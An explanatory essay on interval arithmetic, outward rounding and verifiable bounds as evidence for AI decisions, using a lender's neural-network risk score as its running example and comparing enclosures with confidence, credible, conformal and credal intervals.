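# Interval and analytic bounds as checkable evidence for AI decisions

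## Model scores, rounding and interval arithmetic

Many AI decisions apply a rule to a single computed number. For example, a lender uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay, and refuses everyone whose estimate is above 0.70. The model returns 0.73 for one applicant, so the lender refuses the loan. Later, an outside reviewer, such as a regulator or an expert working for the applicant, asks what the 0.73 proves.

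The score alone proves very little. It is a point value, a single computed number without guaranteed limits, so the reviewer cannot tell how far rounding inside the computer has pushed it from the exact value, which is what the model's formula would give if no step were rounded. The lender could instead offer a lower and an upper limit, with a proof that the exact value lies between them. Such an interval is called an enclosure. The standard tool for producing enclosures is interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, which mathematicians worked out in the 1950s. An enclosure of the score does not show how well the formula predicts who repays.

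### From application to decision

Suppose the lender's model is a neural network, which is a long formula built from multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. Training sets the formula's fixed numbers, called weights, which are the same for every applicant. The formula works in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

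A toy version with two inputs shows all of this. Let the applicant's debt be 0.6 and income 0.3, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first layer has two units:

h₁ = ReLU(2·0.6 − 1·0.3 − 0.5) = ReLU(0.4) = 0.4

h₂ = ReLU(−1·0.6 + 1·0.3 + 0.1) = ReLU(−0.2) = 0

The second layer combines them into one number, z = 3·0.4 − 2·0 − 0.2 = 1.0. This raw output, called a logit, can be any real number. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps it to a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.731. The score is above the threshold of 0.70, so the decision is a refusal.

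A threshold suits a yes-or-no question. If the lender wanted the model to choose among approving, refusing and referring the case to a loan officer, the last layer would output three logits, say 0.4, 2.1 and 1.2, and the model would choose the option with the highest, here refusal. Software often uses a function called softmax to convert logits into positive scores that add up to 1, but softmax keeps their order, so the choice stays the same. A language model running without random sampling chooses its next word fragment the same way, from many thousands of candidates.

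Large networks have the same structure. Their software treats each stage as one step on arrays of numbers, called an operator, such as multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector of inputs. In a matrix multiplication, each unit adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the computer rounds the intermediate results.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores most non-integer values as floating-point numbers, each a fixed number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and the 64-bit format keeps 53 (about sixteen). The computer rounds any value between two neighbouring floating-point numbers to one of them. It has to round even 0.1, which has no finite binary expansion.

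The rounding is at least orderly. Nearly all computers follow IEEE 754, a standard from 1985 that fixes the result of every single addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the usual mode the processor must return the floating-point number nearest to the exact result. Rump (2010), in a long survey of how to get rigorous results from floating-point arithmetic, writes fl(a ∘ b) for the computed result of an operation ∘ and states the consequence as

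a ∘ b = fl(a ∘ b)·(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ u,

apart from a small extra term for results very close to zero. The constant u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. For 64-bit numbers it is 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1·10⁻¹⁶. For 32-bit numbers it is 2⁻²⁴, about 6·10⁻⁸.

These are tiny errors, and most of the time they stay tiny. But a subtraction of nearly equal numbers can strip away the correct leading digits and leave mostly error behind, and then the order of the steps matters a good deal. In 32-bit arithmetic,

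(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0.

Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart near one hundred million. The bracket in the second sum should give −99,999,999, but the format can't represent that number, so the processor returns −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. Moving the brackets can therefore change the result of floating-point addition, and the same is true of multiplication. Rump notes that, under general assumptions, no floating-point system could avoid this.

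Rounding can therefore make a model's score differ between runs. Several processors may split a long sum between them, and how they split it depends on the hardware and the software. Some machines also hold intermediate results in extra precision. The lender and the reviewer could run the same weights on the same application, get slightly different scores, and both report them truthfully.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, too. Rump gives the expression

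21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b), with a = 77617 and b = 33096.

On ordinary hardware, Rump's expression evaluates to roughly 1.1726 in 32-bit arithmetic, in 64-bit arithmetic and in an extended format of about nineteen decimal digits. The exact value is about −0.8274, so even the sign is wrong. The first four terms add up to exactly −2, but the largest of them is near 6.6·10¹⁹, where neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 8,192 apart, and in all three formats the computed sum of the four happens to be 0. An engineer who repeated the calculation in the higher-precision formats would therefore see more digits of the same wrong number and might trust it. The example shows that agreement between precisions does not prove a result correct. It does not show how often real programs go wrong, because Rump designed the expression to fail, and he thinks numerical algorithms are very reliable in general.

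### Calculating with intervals

An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b, both included. Arithmetic on intervals follows four rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] = [smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd; largest of ac, ad, bc, bd]
- [a, b] / [c, d] = [smallest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d; largest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0

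Subtraction pairs opposite endpoints because the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. If we know only that π lies in [3.14, 3.15] and e in [2.71, 2.72], then π − e lies in [3.14 − 2.72, 3.15 − 2.71] = [0.42, 0.44]. The widths add, as they do in addition. Multiplication needs all four endpoint products because negative numbers can change which endpoints give the smallest and largest products. For [−1, 2]·[3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. When both intervals are positive, the product of the lower endpoints is the lower limit and the product of the upper endpoints is the upper limit.

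All four rules have the inclusion property, meaning that if x lies in the interval X and y lies in the interval Y, then x ∘ y lies in X ∘ Y. The result of each operation is therefore an enclosure that can serve as an input to the next. If we replace every operation in a formula with its interval version and start from enclosures of the inputs, the last interval encloses the output. This doesn't require knowing where the function rises or falls, or analyzing it in any other way.

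Suppose that the lender forms a simple score from two ratings, 0.6·x + 0.4·y, and that incomplete records pin x down only to [0.5, 0.7] and y to [0.2, 0.4]. Then

0.6·[0.5, 0.7] + 0.4·[0.2, 0.4] = [0.30, 0.42] + [0.08, 0.16] = [0.38, 0.58].

For any ratings within those limits, the score lies between 0.38 and 0.58. This interval is as narrow as possible, because the lowest ratings give exactly 0.38 and the highest give exactly 0.58. In general, the inclusion property guarantees that the computed interval contains every possible value, but it may also contain values that no input can produce, especially when a variable occurs several times in the formula (the dependency problem).

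### Outward rounding

So far the endpoints have been exact numbers. On a computer they are floating-point numbers, and ordinary rounding can make an interval miss the correct value. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1/3 as 0.333, and the interval [0.333, 0.333] does not contain 1/3. Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up. The machine then returns [0.333, 0.334], which does contain 1/3. If it now multiplies by 3, the exact endpoints are 0.999 and 1.002, and the second needs four digits, so the machine rounds it up to 1.01. The resulting interval, [0.999, 1.01], is slightly wider than necessary but still contains the correct answer, 1. Outward rounding can widen an interval but never makes it exclude a value it should contain.

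Real processors can do this because IEEE 754 provides two further rounding modes, one toward minus infinity and one toward plus infinity. A program computes the lower endpoint in the first mode and the upper endpoint in the second. Rump shows that this is simple for a sum of products, the basic calculation inside a network layer. The program does all the multiplications and additions once in downward mode and once in upward mode, and the two results bracket the exact sum. He also warns that when a program subtracts a product from another number, it must round the product in the opposite direction from the subtraction, because a larger product makes the difference smaller.

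With outward rounding, the computed interval contains the true sum whatever the order of addition. The first of the two 32-bit sums above gives [1, 1]. In the second, the bracketed sum becomes [−100,000,000, −99,999,992], and adding 100,000,000 gives [0, 8]. Both intervals are correct, although the second is much less useful. Without intervals, two machines that used these two orders would print 1 and 0, which contradict each other.

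A wide enclosure can also warn of an inaccurate result. The equation x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0 has a root very close to −1.00·10⁻⁸. Rump evaluates the textbook formula for it in 64-bit arithmetic and gets −0.745·10⁻⁸, which is wrong from the first digit, with no error message. In interval arithmetic, the same formula gives [−1.491, −0.745]·10⁻⁸, which contains the root but is visibly wide. Rump still regards this as a misuse of intervals, because a rearranged formula gives a good answer in either arithmetic. He adds that the width doesn't measure how sensitive the problem itself is, since the interval operations may have caused some of it.

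Outward rounding has to begin with the inputs. In INTLAB, Rump's interval software, a user who types 0.1 as an ordinary number gets an interval that does not contain 0.1, because the surrounding program has already rounded it to the nearest binary floating-point number. Typing it as text lets INTLAB convert it to an interval that does contain 0.1. A model's stored weights are easier to handle because they are already floating-point numbers, so each can enter the calculation as an interval of zero width.

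### From Moore's book to a standard

Archimedes showed that π lies between 223/71 and 22/7, but general rules for calculating with intervals came much later. Rump lists papers by Young (1931), Dwyer (1951) and Warmus (1956) that define interval operations but do not round the endpoints properly or give applications. He credits Teruo Sunaga with being first to most of what followed. Sunaga's master's thesis, written at the University of Tokyo in February 1956, already includes outward rounding and the inclusion property. The thesis was handwritten in Japanese, an English summary appeared in an obscure journal, and few people noticed either. Ramon Moore had the idea independently in 1958, and his doctoral thesis and the book based on it, *Interval Analysis* (1966), made the method widely known.

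Enthusiasts then oversold interval arithmetic. Replacing every operation in an existing program with its interval version usually gives bounds that are correct but far too wide, and the method acquired what Rump calls a "dubious reputation". The field has since recovered, is now often called validated numerics, and uses intervals more selectively. A mathematician first proves a theorem, and a computer then checks the theorem's conditions using rigorous bounds. The conclusion is certain if the check succeeds, but may still be true or false if it fails.

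The best-known success of interval arithmetic is a proof about the Lorenz equations, three short equations that Edward Lorenz introduced in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere. Simulations suggested that almost every starting point is drawn toward one intricate set, called a strange attractor, but simulations compute only point values, and for decades nobody could prove it. Stephen Smale included the question in his list of mathematical problems for the twenty-first century. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, settled it with an algorithm that proves the theorem if it runs successfully to the end. His programs cover part of a plane with small rectangles and follow each one along the flow, using interval arithmetic with directed rounding so that the computed boxes always contain the true paths. When a rectangle grows too large, the programs split it. Near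 the origin, the flow becomes too slow for the numerical method, so the programs stop and Tucker uses estimates derived by hand.

Tucker published the source code and starting data with the paper, which let others examine the evidence. This mattered because the certainty of such a proof depends on the programs being correct, and he found and fixed some bugs in his. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, later certified the computations with an algorithm he had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

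By then, according to Revol (2017) in *Introduction to the IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic*, different interval libraries used different definitions, so their users could not share programs or test cases. Everyone agreed on [1, 2] + [3, 5], but not on [4, 6]/[0, 1], where the divisor contains zero. A working group developed a common standard from 2008 to 2015, and IEEE (2015), the engineering body that also issues the floating-point standard, published it in June 2015 as IEEE 1788-2015. The standard makes the inclusion property compulsory and, for most operations, requires the narrowest interval that the number format allows, so a checker can recompute results against a fixed definition.

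The standard has not been widely adopted. In 2017, Revol knew of only two libraries that complied with it, and the developers of both had left academia. In March 2026, IEEE moved the standard to "Inactive-Reserved" status, an administrative step for standards that have gone ten years without a revision. IEEE still lists a simplified 2017 version, which covers the most commonly used operations, as current.

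## How bounded evidence differs from a point value

A lender who reports a score of 0.73 claims that a certain program printed 0.73. The lender may also mean that the exact value is close to 0.73, but unless the lender says how close, a reviewer can't refute this with another number. If the reviewer reruns the program and gets 0.7298, the difference could come from a mistake, fraud or adding numbers in a different order.

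A lender who reports that the exact score lies in [0.729, 0.733] takes a larger risk, because a single fact can refute the claim. A proof that the exact score is 0.74 would refute it, and so would a sound enclosure that does not overlap the lender's, such as [0.735, 0.738]. If the reviewer instead finds [0.730, 0.736] and both calculations are sound, the exact score lies in the overlap, [0.730, 0.733].

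An enclosure becomes bounded evidence when someone offers it to support a decision and supplies the assumptions and data an outsider needs to check it. For the loan, these include the applicant's entries, the weights, the formula and the name of the quantity the interval encloses. The outsider also needs either a program that recomputes the endpoints or a certificate, a data object that lets a checker confirm a bound without repeating the search that found it. The name of the quantity matters because people use pairs of numbers for several different purposes.

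### Five readings of [0.42, 0.81]

Suppose the reviewer finds the pair [0.42, 0.81] in the applicant's file with no explanation. It could be any of the following.

| Reading | Guarantee | Assumptions | This case or a long run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure of a model's output | The exact score lies in the interval | The inputs lie in their stated ranges, the formula is the right one, and the program is correct | This case |
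| 95% confidence interval | The procedure gives intervals that contain the true parameter in 95% of repeated samples | The statistical model of the sampling is right | A long run of samples |
| 95% credible interval | Given the data, the parameter lies in the interval with probability 0.95 | The prior and the statistical model are right | This case |
| 95% conformal prediction interval | The procedure gives intervals that contain the new outcome with probability at least 0.95 | Past cases and the new case are exchangeable | An average over many cases |
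| Interval of probabilities | Every probability function in a given set puts the event's probability in the interval | The set includes every function that fits the evidence | This case |

An exact score of 0.82 would show that the enclosure rests on a false assumption or a faulty program. The three 95% intervals can miss the true value, so a single miss doesn't refute them. A critic needs many cases to show that a procedure misses too often.

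The confidence interval is the easiest to misread. The lender uses a sample to estimate a parameter, a fixed but unknown number such as the share of all its customers who fail to repay. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) distinguish the procedure from the interval it yields. Before sampling, a 95% procedure has a 95% chance of yielding an interval that contains the parameter. Once the lender has drawn a sample and calculated [0.42, 0.81], that interval either contains the parameter or doesn't. In their simplest example, a procedure takes two observations from a continuous population and returns all real numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The result contains the population mean half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the result knows whether it contains the mean. Jerzy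 Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, also refused to attach the procedure's probability to a particular interval.

Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, thinks this refusal goes too far. Lee imagines a statistician who must predict whether one interval contains its parameter and who loses points for bad predictions. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and result, a forecast of 1 for every 95% interval loses 0.05 on average. A forecast of 0.95 loses 0.0475, the lowest average loss of any constant forecast. Lee therefore accepts 95% as a forecast for a single interval, unless something visible in the interval justifies another number. For example, if the interval contains all real numbers, the forecast should be 1. Even if Lee is right, the lender has a good forecast about [0.42, 0.81] but no proof.

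Trained readers often miss these points. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. They found misunderstandings in every group, and participants often thought a confidence interval gave the probability that the true value lay within it. Some of those participants may have been thinking of something like Lee's forecast, but a lender still can't count on a reviewer to read an unexplained interval correctly.

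A Bayesian credible interval gives a probability that the parameter lies between its two computed endpoints, and *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) recommends it to anyone who wants such a probability. The statistician starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the parameter before the data come in, updates it with the data, and marks off a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. Two statisticians with different priors can therefore get different intervals from the same sample. According to *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025), critics point out that such intervals can easily contain the truth more or less often than their stated level unless the model is correct, which practitioners can rarely ensure. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) warns that faulty assumptions can make both confidence and Bayesian intervals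 look precise, and prefers the more modest name "compatibility intervals".

A conformal prediction interval concerns an outcome not yet observed, such as the share of the loan that this applicant will leave unpaid. The lender takes 99 past borrowers whose records were not used in training and measures how far the model's prediction was from the actual share for each. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 0.195 and the model predicts 0.615 for the new applicant, the interval is 0.615 ± 0.195, or [0.42, 0.81].

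The guarantee needs the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same in whatever order they come. The new applicant's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) states the general theorem as

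P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the information about a case, Y is the outcome, C is the interval and α is the permitted rate of misses, here 0.05.

The theorem holds however bad the model is, according to *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). But the 95% is an average over possible sets of past borrowers as well as over applicants, and an unlucky set can give poor coverage, according to the same paper. Coverage can also differ between groups, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). If 90% of applicants are salaried and their intervals succeed 98% of the time, while the other 10% are self-employed and theirs succeed 68% of the time, the overall rate is still 95%.

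A self-employed applicant would want a guarantee for their own case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that such guarantees can't be exact without assumptions about the distribution of the data. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops compromises between guarantees that hold on average and guarantees for each individual. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, observes that many probabilistic guarantees are relative to a reference class, the group being averaged over. He would let such guarantees contribute to the certificate behind an AI system's claim, but he doesn't accept them as sufficient grounds for making the claim.

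In the last reading, the endpoints are probabilities. Suppose the lender puts the probability that the applicant loses a major customer at 0.42 and the probability that the loan's guarantor withdraws at 0.39, but does not know how the two events are connected. The probability that at least one happens cannot be below 0.42, the larger of the two, or above 0.81, their sum. Many probability functions fit these facts, and together they form a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists unknown connections between events among the reasons for using such sets.

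This interval is proved from two stated premises, so it must contain the probability if those premises hold. Other probability intervals only record a spread of opinion, such as when one expert gives 0.42 and another gives 0.81. An interval's width can also depend on a setting. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) derives probability intervals from all the models that fit the data well enough, with a parameter α setting the threshold. At α = 1, only the best-fitting model's predictions remain, and as α approaches 0, the intervals grow to include every possible probability. A reviewer therefore needs to know α to interpret the width.

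### Bounded and recomputable are separate properties

The two-input network from the previous section illustrates the difference. For a debt of 0.6 and an income of 0.3, its exact score is 0.73106 to five digits. The lender could report this score in four ways:

- Bounded and recomputable: the lender publishes the weights, the two entries and a program that rounds outward. The program prints [0.731, 0.732], and the reviewer runs it and gets the same interval.
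- Bounded but not recomputable: the lender reports [0.731, 0.732] and keeps the weights and the method secret. The interval does contain the exact score, but the reviewer has to take the lender's word for it.
- Recomputable but not bounded: the lender publishes the code and every detail of the hardware and software, and the reviewer's run returns 0.7310586, the same as the lender's in every digit. The lender has given no limits on the rounding error.
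- Neither: an employee asks a commercial chatbot for a risk score and writes down 0.73. The chatbot samples its answers at random, and its provider later withdraws the model.

A reviewer is most likely to overrate the recomputable point value. Bitwise reproduction, a rerun that gives exactly the same digits, is good evidence that the lender reported the program's output honestly. It doesn't show that the output is accurate, since Rump's expression gave matching wrong answers in three number formats. It also doesn't show what happens at nearby inputs. If the applicant's debt were 0.57 instead of 0.60, the network's score would be 0.694, below the threshold of 0.70, and the lender would approve the loan.

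The lender has to start from a range of debts to see this, because an enclosure of the score at a debt of exactly 0.60 would not show it either. With the same income and any debt in [0.57, 0.63], interval arithmetic bounds the score within [0.694, 0.765]. This range includes the threshold, so the decision remains open until someone establishes the debt more precisely.

### Very wide and very narrow enclosures

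A lender who reports [0, 1] as an enclosure of an applicant's probability of default is right, because every probability lies in that interval, and a reviewer can confirm this without opening the applicant's file. But the lender could report the same interval for any applicant, so the enclosure, though sound, supports neither a refusal nor an approval and fails as bounded evidence for the decision. It may still be an honest admission that the lender's method produced nothing narrower, and the lender can replace it if a better method later gives [0.42, 0.81].

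In the theory of imprecise probability, [0, 1] can represent suspended judgement, and it is much harder to narrow with evidence. Suppose customers who will default are three times as likely to miss an electricity bill as those who will repay. By Bayes' rule, a missed bill changes a prior probability of default p to 3p/(1 + 2p). This formula maps the interval [0, 1] onto itself, so a lender who starts from [0, 1] still has [0, 1] afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia and reports several proposed remedies, such as ruling out [0, 1] as a starting point.

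At the other extreme, a program could compute a score from the letters of the applicant's name. An enclosure of that score could be sound, easy to check, and almost a single point, even if the score had no bearing on repayment. The enclosure would be good evidence of the program's output, but the lender would need separate evidence from the records of past borrowers to tell whether the score predicts repayment.

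A similar mistake in statistics is to give one estimate more weight than another because its interval is narrower. Morey and colleagues describe a senior researcher and a student who randomly split the data of 50 participants into two halves of 25. The student's 95% interval for the mean is 52 ± 2 and the senior researcher's is 53 ± 4, so the student wants to give her estimate more weight. But because the halves are the same size, the mean of all 50 must be 52.5, the plain average of the two estimates, and her weighting would give a different number.

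Software documentation can blur these distinctions. calibrated_explanations, an open-source Python library, attaches intervals to predicted probabilities, such as 0.73 [0.65, 0.81] for the approval of a loan application. Its guide to the EU's AI Act recommends the intervals as audit evidence and calls their statistical coverage a "certifiable bound", although it disclaims any guarantee of legal compliance. The intervals are statistical estimates based on a held-out set of past cases, and they are not certain to contain an individual applicant's true probability. The guide's sample code for measuring how often the intervals succeed checks whether the model's own probability lies within the library's limits around it, so a high success rate would be very little evidence about actual outcomes.

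### Grades for numerical evidence

Mathematicians who work with AI systems also have to decide how much a computed number proves. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, examine recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They propose four grades for the numerical part of an argument:

- N-0: the proof does not depend on any numerical work.
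- N-1: floating-point experiments, random simulations or plots support the claim.
- N-2: a rigorous certificate establishes a precisely stated finite claim, for example through exact fractions, an exhaustive check or interval arithmetic with outward rounding.
- N-3: someone has independently reproduced the certificate, or a formal proof covers both its checker and its connection to the theorem.

By these definitions, an ordinary point value is graded N-1. A rerun that reproduces it bit for bit doesn't change that, because reproduction raises the grade only of results that were already certificates. Bounded evidence is graded N-2, or N-3 after an independent check. A single number can also reach N-2 if the program computes it exactly, since it then has no rounding error to bound.

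One article may need several grades. Mahdavifar and Beirami studied how much information a few bits can keep about a noisy signal. They used an exhaustive count to establish which construction is best within one family, and Tian and Narayanan grade that count N-2. Random searches outside the family found no counterexample to a broader conjecture. These searches rate N-1, and the conjecture remains open.

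Tian and Narayanan grade the reasoning on a second scale, from A-0 (nobody has completely checked it) to A-3 (a proof assistant has). The weakest necessary step limits the whole argument. Papailiopoulos used several AI systems to bound the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits to within a hundredth of a bit. Capacity is the highest rate at which the channel can carry information reliably. He published exact and interval checks of the numbers, which earn N-2. But he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof linking those numbers to the capacity, so Tian and Narayanan infer A-0 and call the result provisional. Similarly, an enclosure can certify the lender's score, but the refusal also depends on the link between the score and repayment.

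The scales have limits as a model for AI decisions. Tian and Narayanan assign the grades from public descriptions, infer some of them, and invite corrections. They also designed the scales for theorems, where a checkable proof links the numbers to the conclusion. In the lender's case, the link is a statistical claim about borrowers, which neither scale has a grade for.

### The objection from published code

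A critic could reply that bounds are unnecessary if the lender publishes the code, the weights and the application, because the point value is then as verifiable as any bound. The reviewer can rerun the model, try nearby inputs and study the rounding. If they want an enclosure, they can evaluate the same formula in interval arithmetic.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher describe asking an AI system whether n = 474,397,531 is prime. The system wrote a short program that tried every possible divisor up to the square root of n, about 21,781, and answered yes. Bowers and Ludäscher do not count this as independently verifiable evidence, because a sceptic still has to trust the code. The system then supplied a certificate: the factorization n − 1 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 251³ and the number a = 46,305,020. To check it, the sceptic raises a to the power n −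 1, divides by n and confirms that the remainder is 1. They then repeat this with the powers (n − 1)/2, (n − 1)/3, (n − 1)/5 and (n − 1)/251, and confirm that none of these remainders is 1. A theorem guarantees that only a prime n can pass. The sceptic can do all of this with their own tools, without running the system's program.

In this example the critic has a good case, and Bowers and Ludäscher judge the code too harshly. The program is two lines long and uses exact whole numbers, so a sceptic could read it or write another in a minute, and a correct run proves the answer. A neural network's program, by contrast, may be correct and still print a rounded score, and a rerun confirms only that the program prints that score. The reviewer would have to add an error analysis or an interval calculation to learn how far the exact value might be from 0.73. The reviewer would then have produced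 bounded evidence that the lender did not have when it refused the loan.

A bound does not replace publishing the code, and a reviewer cannot check a lender's enclosure without the code or a certificate. With the code, the reviewer can construct an enclosure even if the lender never offered one. The interval program may also contain mistakes, as Tucker found when he checked his own. When a score is far from its threshold and the calculation is short, a rerun and a rough estimate of the rounding error may be all a reviewer needs.

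## When a bound settles a decision

A bound settles a decision when every value inside it leads to the same outcome. Suppose the lender refuses any application whose exact score s is at or above a threshold τ, and a sound method gives an enclosure [ℓ, u] of s. The rule for the claim "the score reaches the threshold" is:

- If ℓ ≥ τ, assert the claim.
- If u < τ, deny the claim.
- Otherwise, return undecided.

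The lender refuses the loan if it asserts the claim and approves the loan if it denies the claim. With a threshold of 0.70, [0.729, 0.733] leads to a refusal and [0.61, 0.66] leads to an approval. Both [0.694, 0.765] and [0.68, 0.70] leave the case undecided, the second because the score could be exactly 0.70. If the lender refused only scores above 0.70, it would need ℓ > 0.70 to assert the claim and u ≤ 0.70 to deny it, so [0.68, 0.70] would lead to an approval.

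The proof uses soundness, which means that ℓ ≤ s ≤ u. If ℓ ≥ τ, then s ≥ ℓ ≥ τ, and if u < τ, then s ≤ u < τ.

Tightening a sound bound never reverses a settled result. A tighter enclosure [ℓ′, u′] lies inside the old one, so ℓ′ ≥ ℓ and u′ ≤ u. If ℓ was at or above τ, so is ℓ′, and if u was below τ, so is u′. Further tightening can therefore change a case only from undecided to settled. Two sound methods may give enclosures where neither contains the other, but they can't settle the case in opposite ways, because the exact score lies in both. To keep a later, wider interval from undoing a result, Jülich suggests retaining the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit found so far.

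Better computation doesn't always help. It can't settle the case of [0.694, 0.765], because debts at the two ends of the lender's range actually produce those scores.

### The highest score and the top k

When a model chooses the option with the highest score, the lender needs an enclosure for each option. Option i is certain to win if its lower limit is above the upper limit of every other option j, because then

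zᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ > uⱼ ≥ zⱼ.

To rule option i out, the lender needs only one competitor whose lower limit is above uᵢ.

The same inequality settles a top-k set, the k highest-scoring items in a list. A set S of k items is the top k if every lower limit inside S exceeds every upper limit outside it, because each exact score in S is then higher than each exact score outside. We can check this by comparing the smallest lower limit inside S with the largest upper limit outside. Tightening the bounds can only raise the lower limits and reduce the upper ones, so it can't reverse these results either.

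Suppose the lender's model has three options, whose logits are enclosed by [1.6, 2.6] for refusing, [0.7, 1.7] for referring the case to a loan officer, and [0.1, 0.6] for approving. These bounds don't settle whether refusing or referring wins, because the lower bound for refusing, 1.6, is below the upper bound for referring, 1.7. But approving certainly ranks last, because its upper bound, 0.6, is below the lower bounds of the other two.

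The lender may still find the winner by bounding the difference between two logits. Suppose the logit for refusing is x + 1.6 and the logit for referring is x + 0.7, and the lender knows only that x lies in [0, 1]. The separate enclosures overlap, but the difference is 0.9 whatever x is, so refusal wins. Jülich presents the two tests as equivalent, but this example shows that the difference test can settle more cases.

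### A test on faulty processors

The top-k rule needs a bound on every score in the list, since an error in one score can change another item's rank. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, a study of biomedical research agents, which are AI systems that run scientific software and choose which experiments to do next. The graphics processors (GPUs) in the study sometimes returned wrong numbers without an error message. A neural network scored 2,009 compounds for the risk of blocking hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, and an agent selected the 402 highest-scoring compounds for measurement. Two compounds entered the list although their own scores had not changed, because the faults had lowered competing scores.

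Yi and colleagues state the threshold and top-k rules as a corollary about error bounds. If a computed score sᵢ differs from the reference score by at most eᵢ, the reference score lies in [sᵢ − eᵢ, sᵢ + eᵢ], and the rules apply to these intervals. When all scores share the same bound e, two computed scores must differ by more than 2e for the order of their reference scores to be certain. The reference score is the number that healthy hardware would produce in the same 16-bit format, so these intervals might not contain the exact value of the model's formula.

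The corollary supports a procedure for resolving undecided cases. The agent may act only if every combination of scores within the bounds gives the same decision. Otherwise, trusted hardware recomputes at least one more score, which shrinks that score's interval to a point. With n scores, this settles the decision in at most n rounds.

The experiments tested the procedure with a margin rule instead of proven intervals. After recomputing the scores that arithmetic checks had flagged, Yi and colleagues took the largest error that had remained after the same step in 16 earlier faulty runs, doubled it to get 0.009354, and recomputed the scores of all 68 compounds closer than that to a decision boundary. The decisions then matched the healthy ones in all 16 new runs. But five errors in the new runs were larger than the earlier maximum, and one reached 0.0311. Intervals based on the earlier maximum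 would not have contained the reference scores in these five cases, and the decisions still matched only because the scores were far from any boundary. Yi and colleagues therefore call the margin rule empirical, and they recomputed every score in their experiments on authorizing actions.

A checksum compares the sum of a row or column of results with the sum it should have. This can locate a faulty calculation, but it doesn't bound the error in any single score, because errors can cancel. If one entry is 0.2 too high and another is 0.2 too low, the sum is still right.

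Valid bounds can also leave many decisions unsettled. In another experiment, the software shortlisted the 24 candidates whose predicted values were nearest a threshold. Yi and colleagues had the values from healthy processors, so they knew the largest error in each of 144 comparisons. They checked whether the 24th and 25th candidates' distances from the threshold differed by more than twice that error, which would prove that the shortlist was unchanged. The test certified 16 shortlists. Another 62 had changed, and the remaining 66 were unchanged but could not be certified, partly because the test applies the largest error to every candidate, so one badly corrupted value widens all the intervals. Ordinary rounding errors would usually be much smaller than the errors of these faulty processors.

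### Jülich's proposal

Jülich wants to bar AI systems in high-stakes domains such as credit, elections and medical triage from asserting or denying a claim without a certificate that outsiders can inspect and contest. Without one, a system would have to answer "Undetermined" and give a reason. He takes the idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone has proved it. In Brouwer's mathematics, a real number is an unending sequence of ever narrower intervals, and Jülich proposes to treat a model's score the same way.

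Jülich distinguishes claims about the model, such as "the score lies in [0.729, 0.733]", from claims about the world, such as "this applicant will not repay". An enclosure of the score can prove the first kind but not the second. He connects them through a claim about entitlement, which says that the system may assert or deny the claim about the world, given a declared standard of evidence, a threshold and the public record on a certain date. His three statuses apply to this entitlement, and he does not treat "Undetermined" as a third truth value.

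The certificate has eight fields, shown here with a loan as the example.

| Field | Possible contents for a loan |
|---|---|
| Type | A formal calculation combined with official records |
| Claim | The lender is entitled to assert that the applicant is too great a risk |
| Witness | The enclosure [0.729, 0.733], in a form a checker can confirm |
| Assumptions | The entries are correct, and the processor rounds as stated |
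| Scope | The kinds of applicant and the country covered |
| Record time | The date of the financial records |
| Configuration time | The date that fixes the versions of the model and the checking software |
| Provenance | Where the records came from, and who produced the certificate and how |

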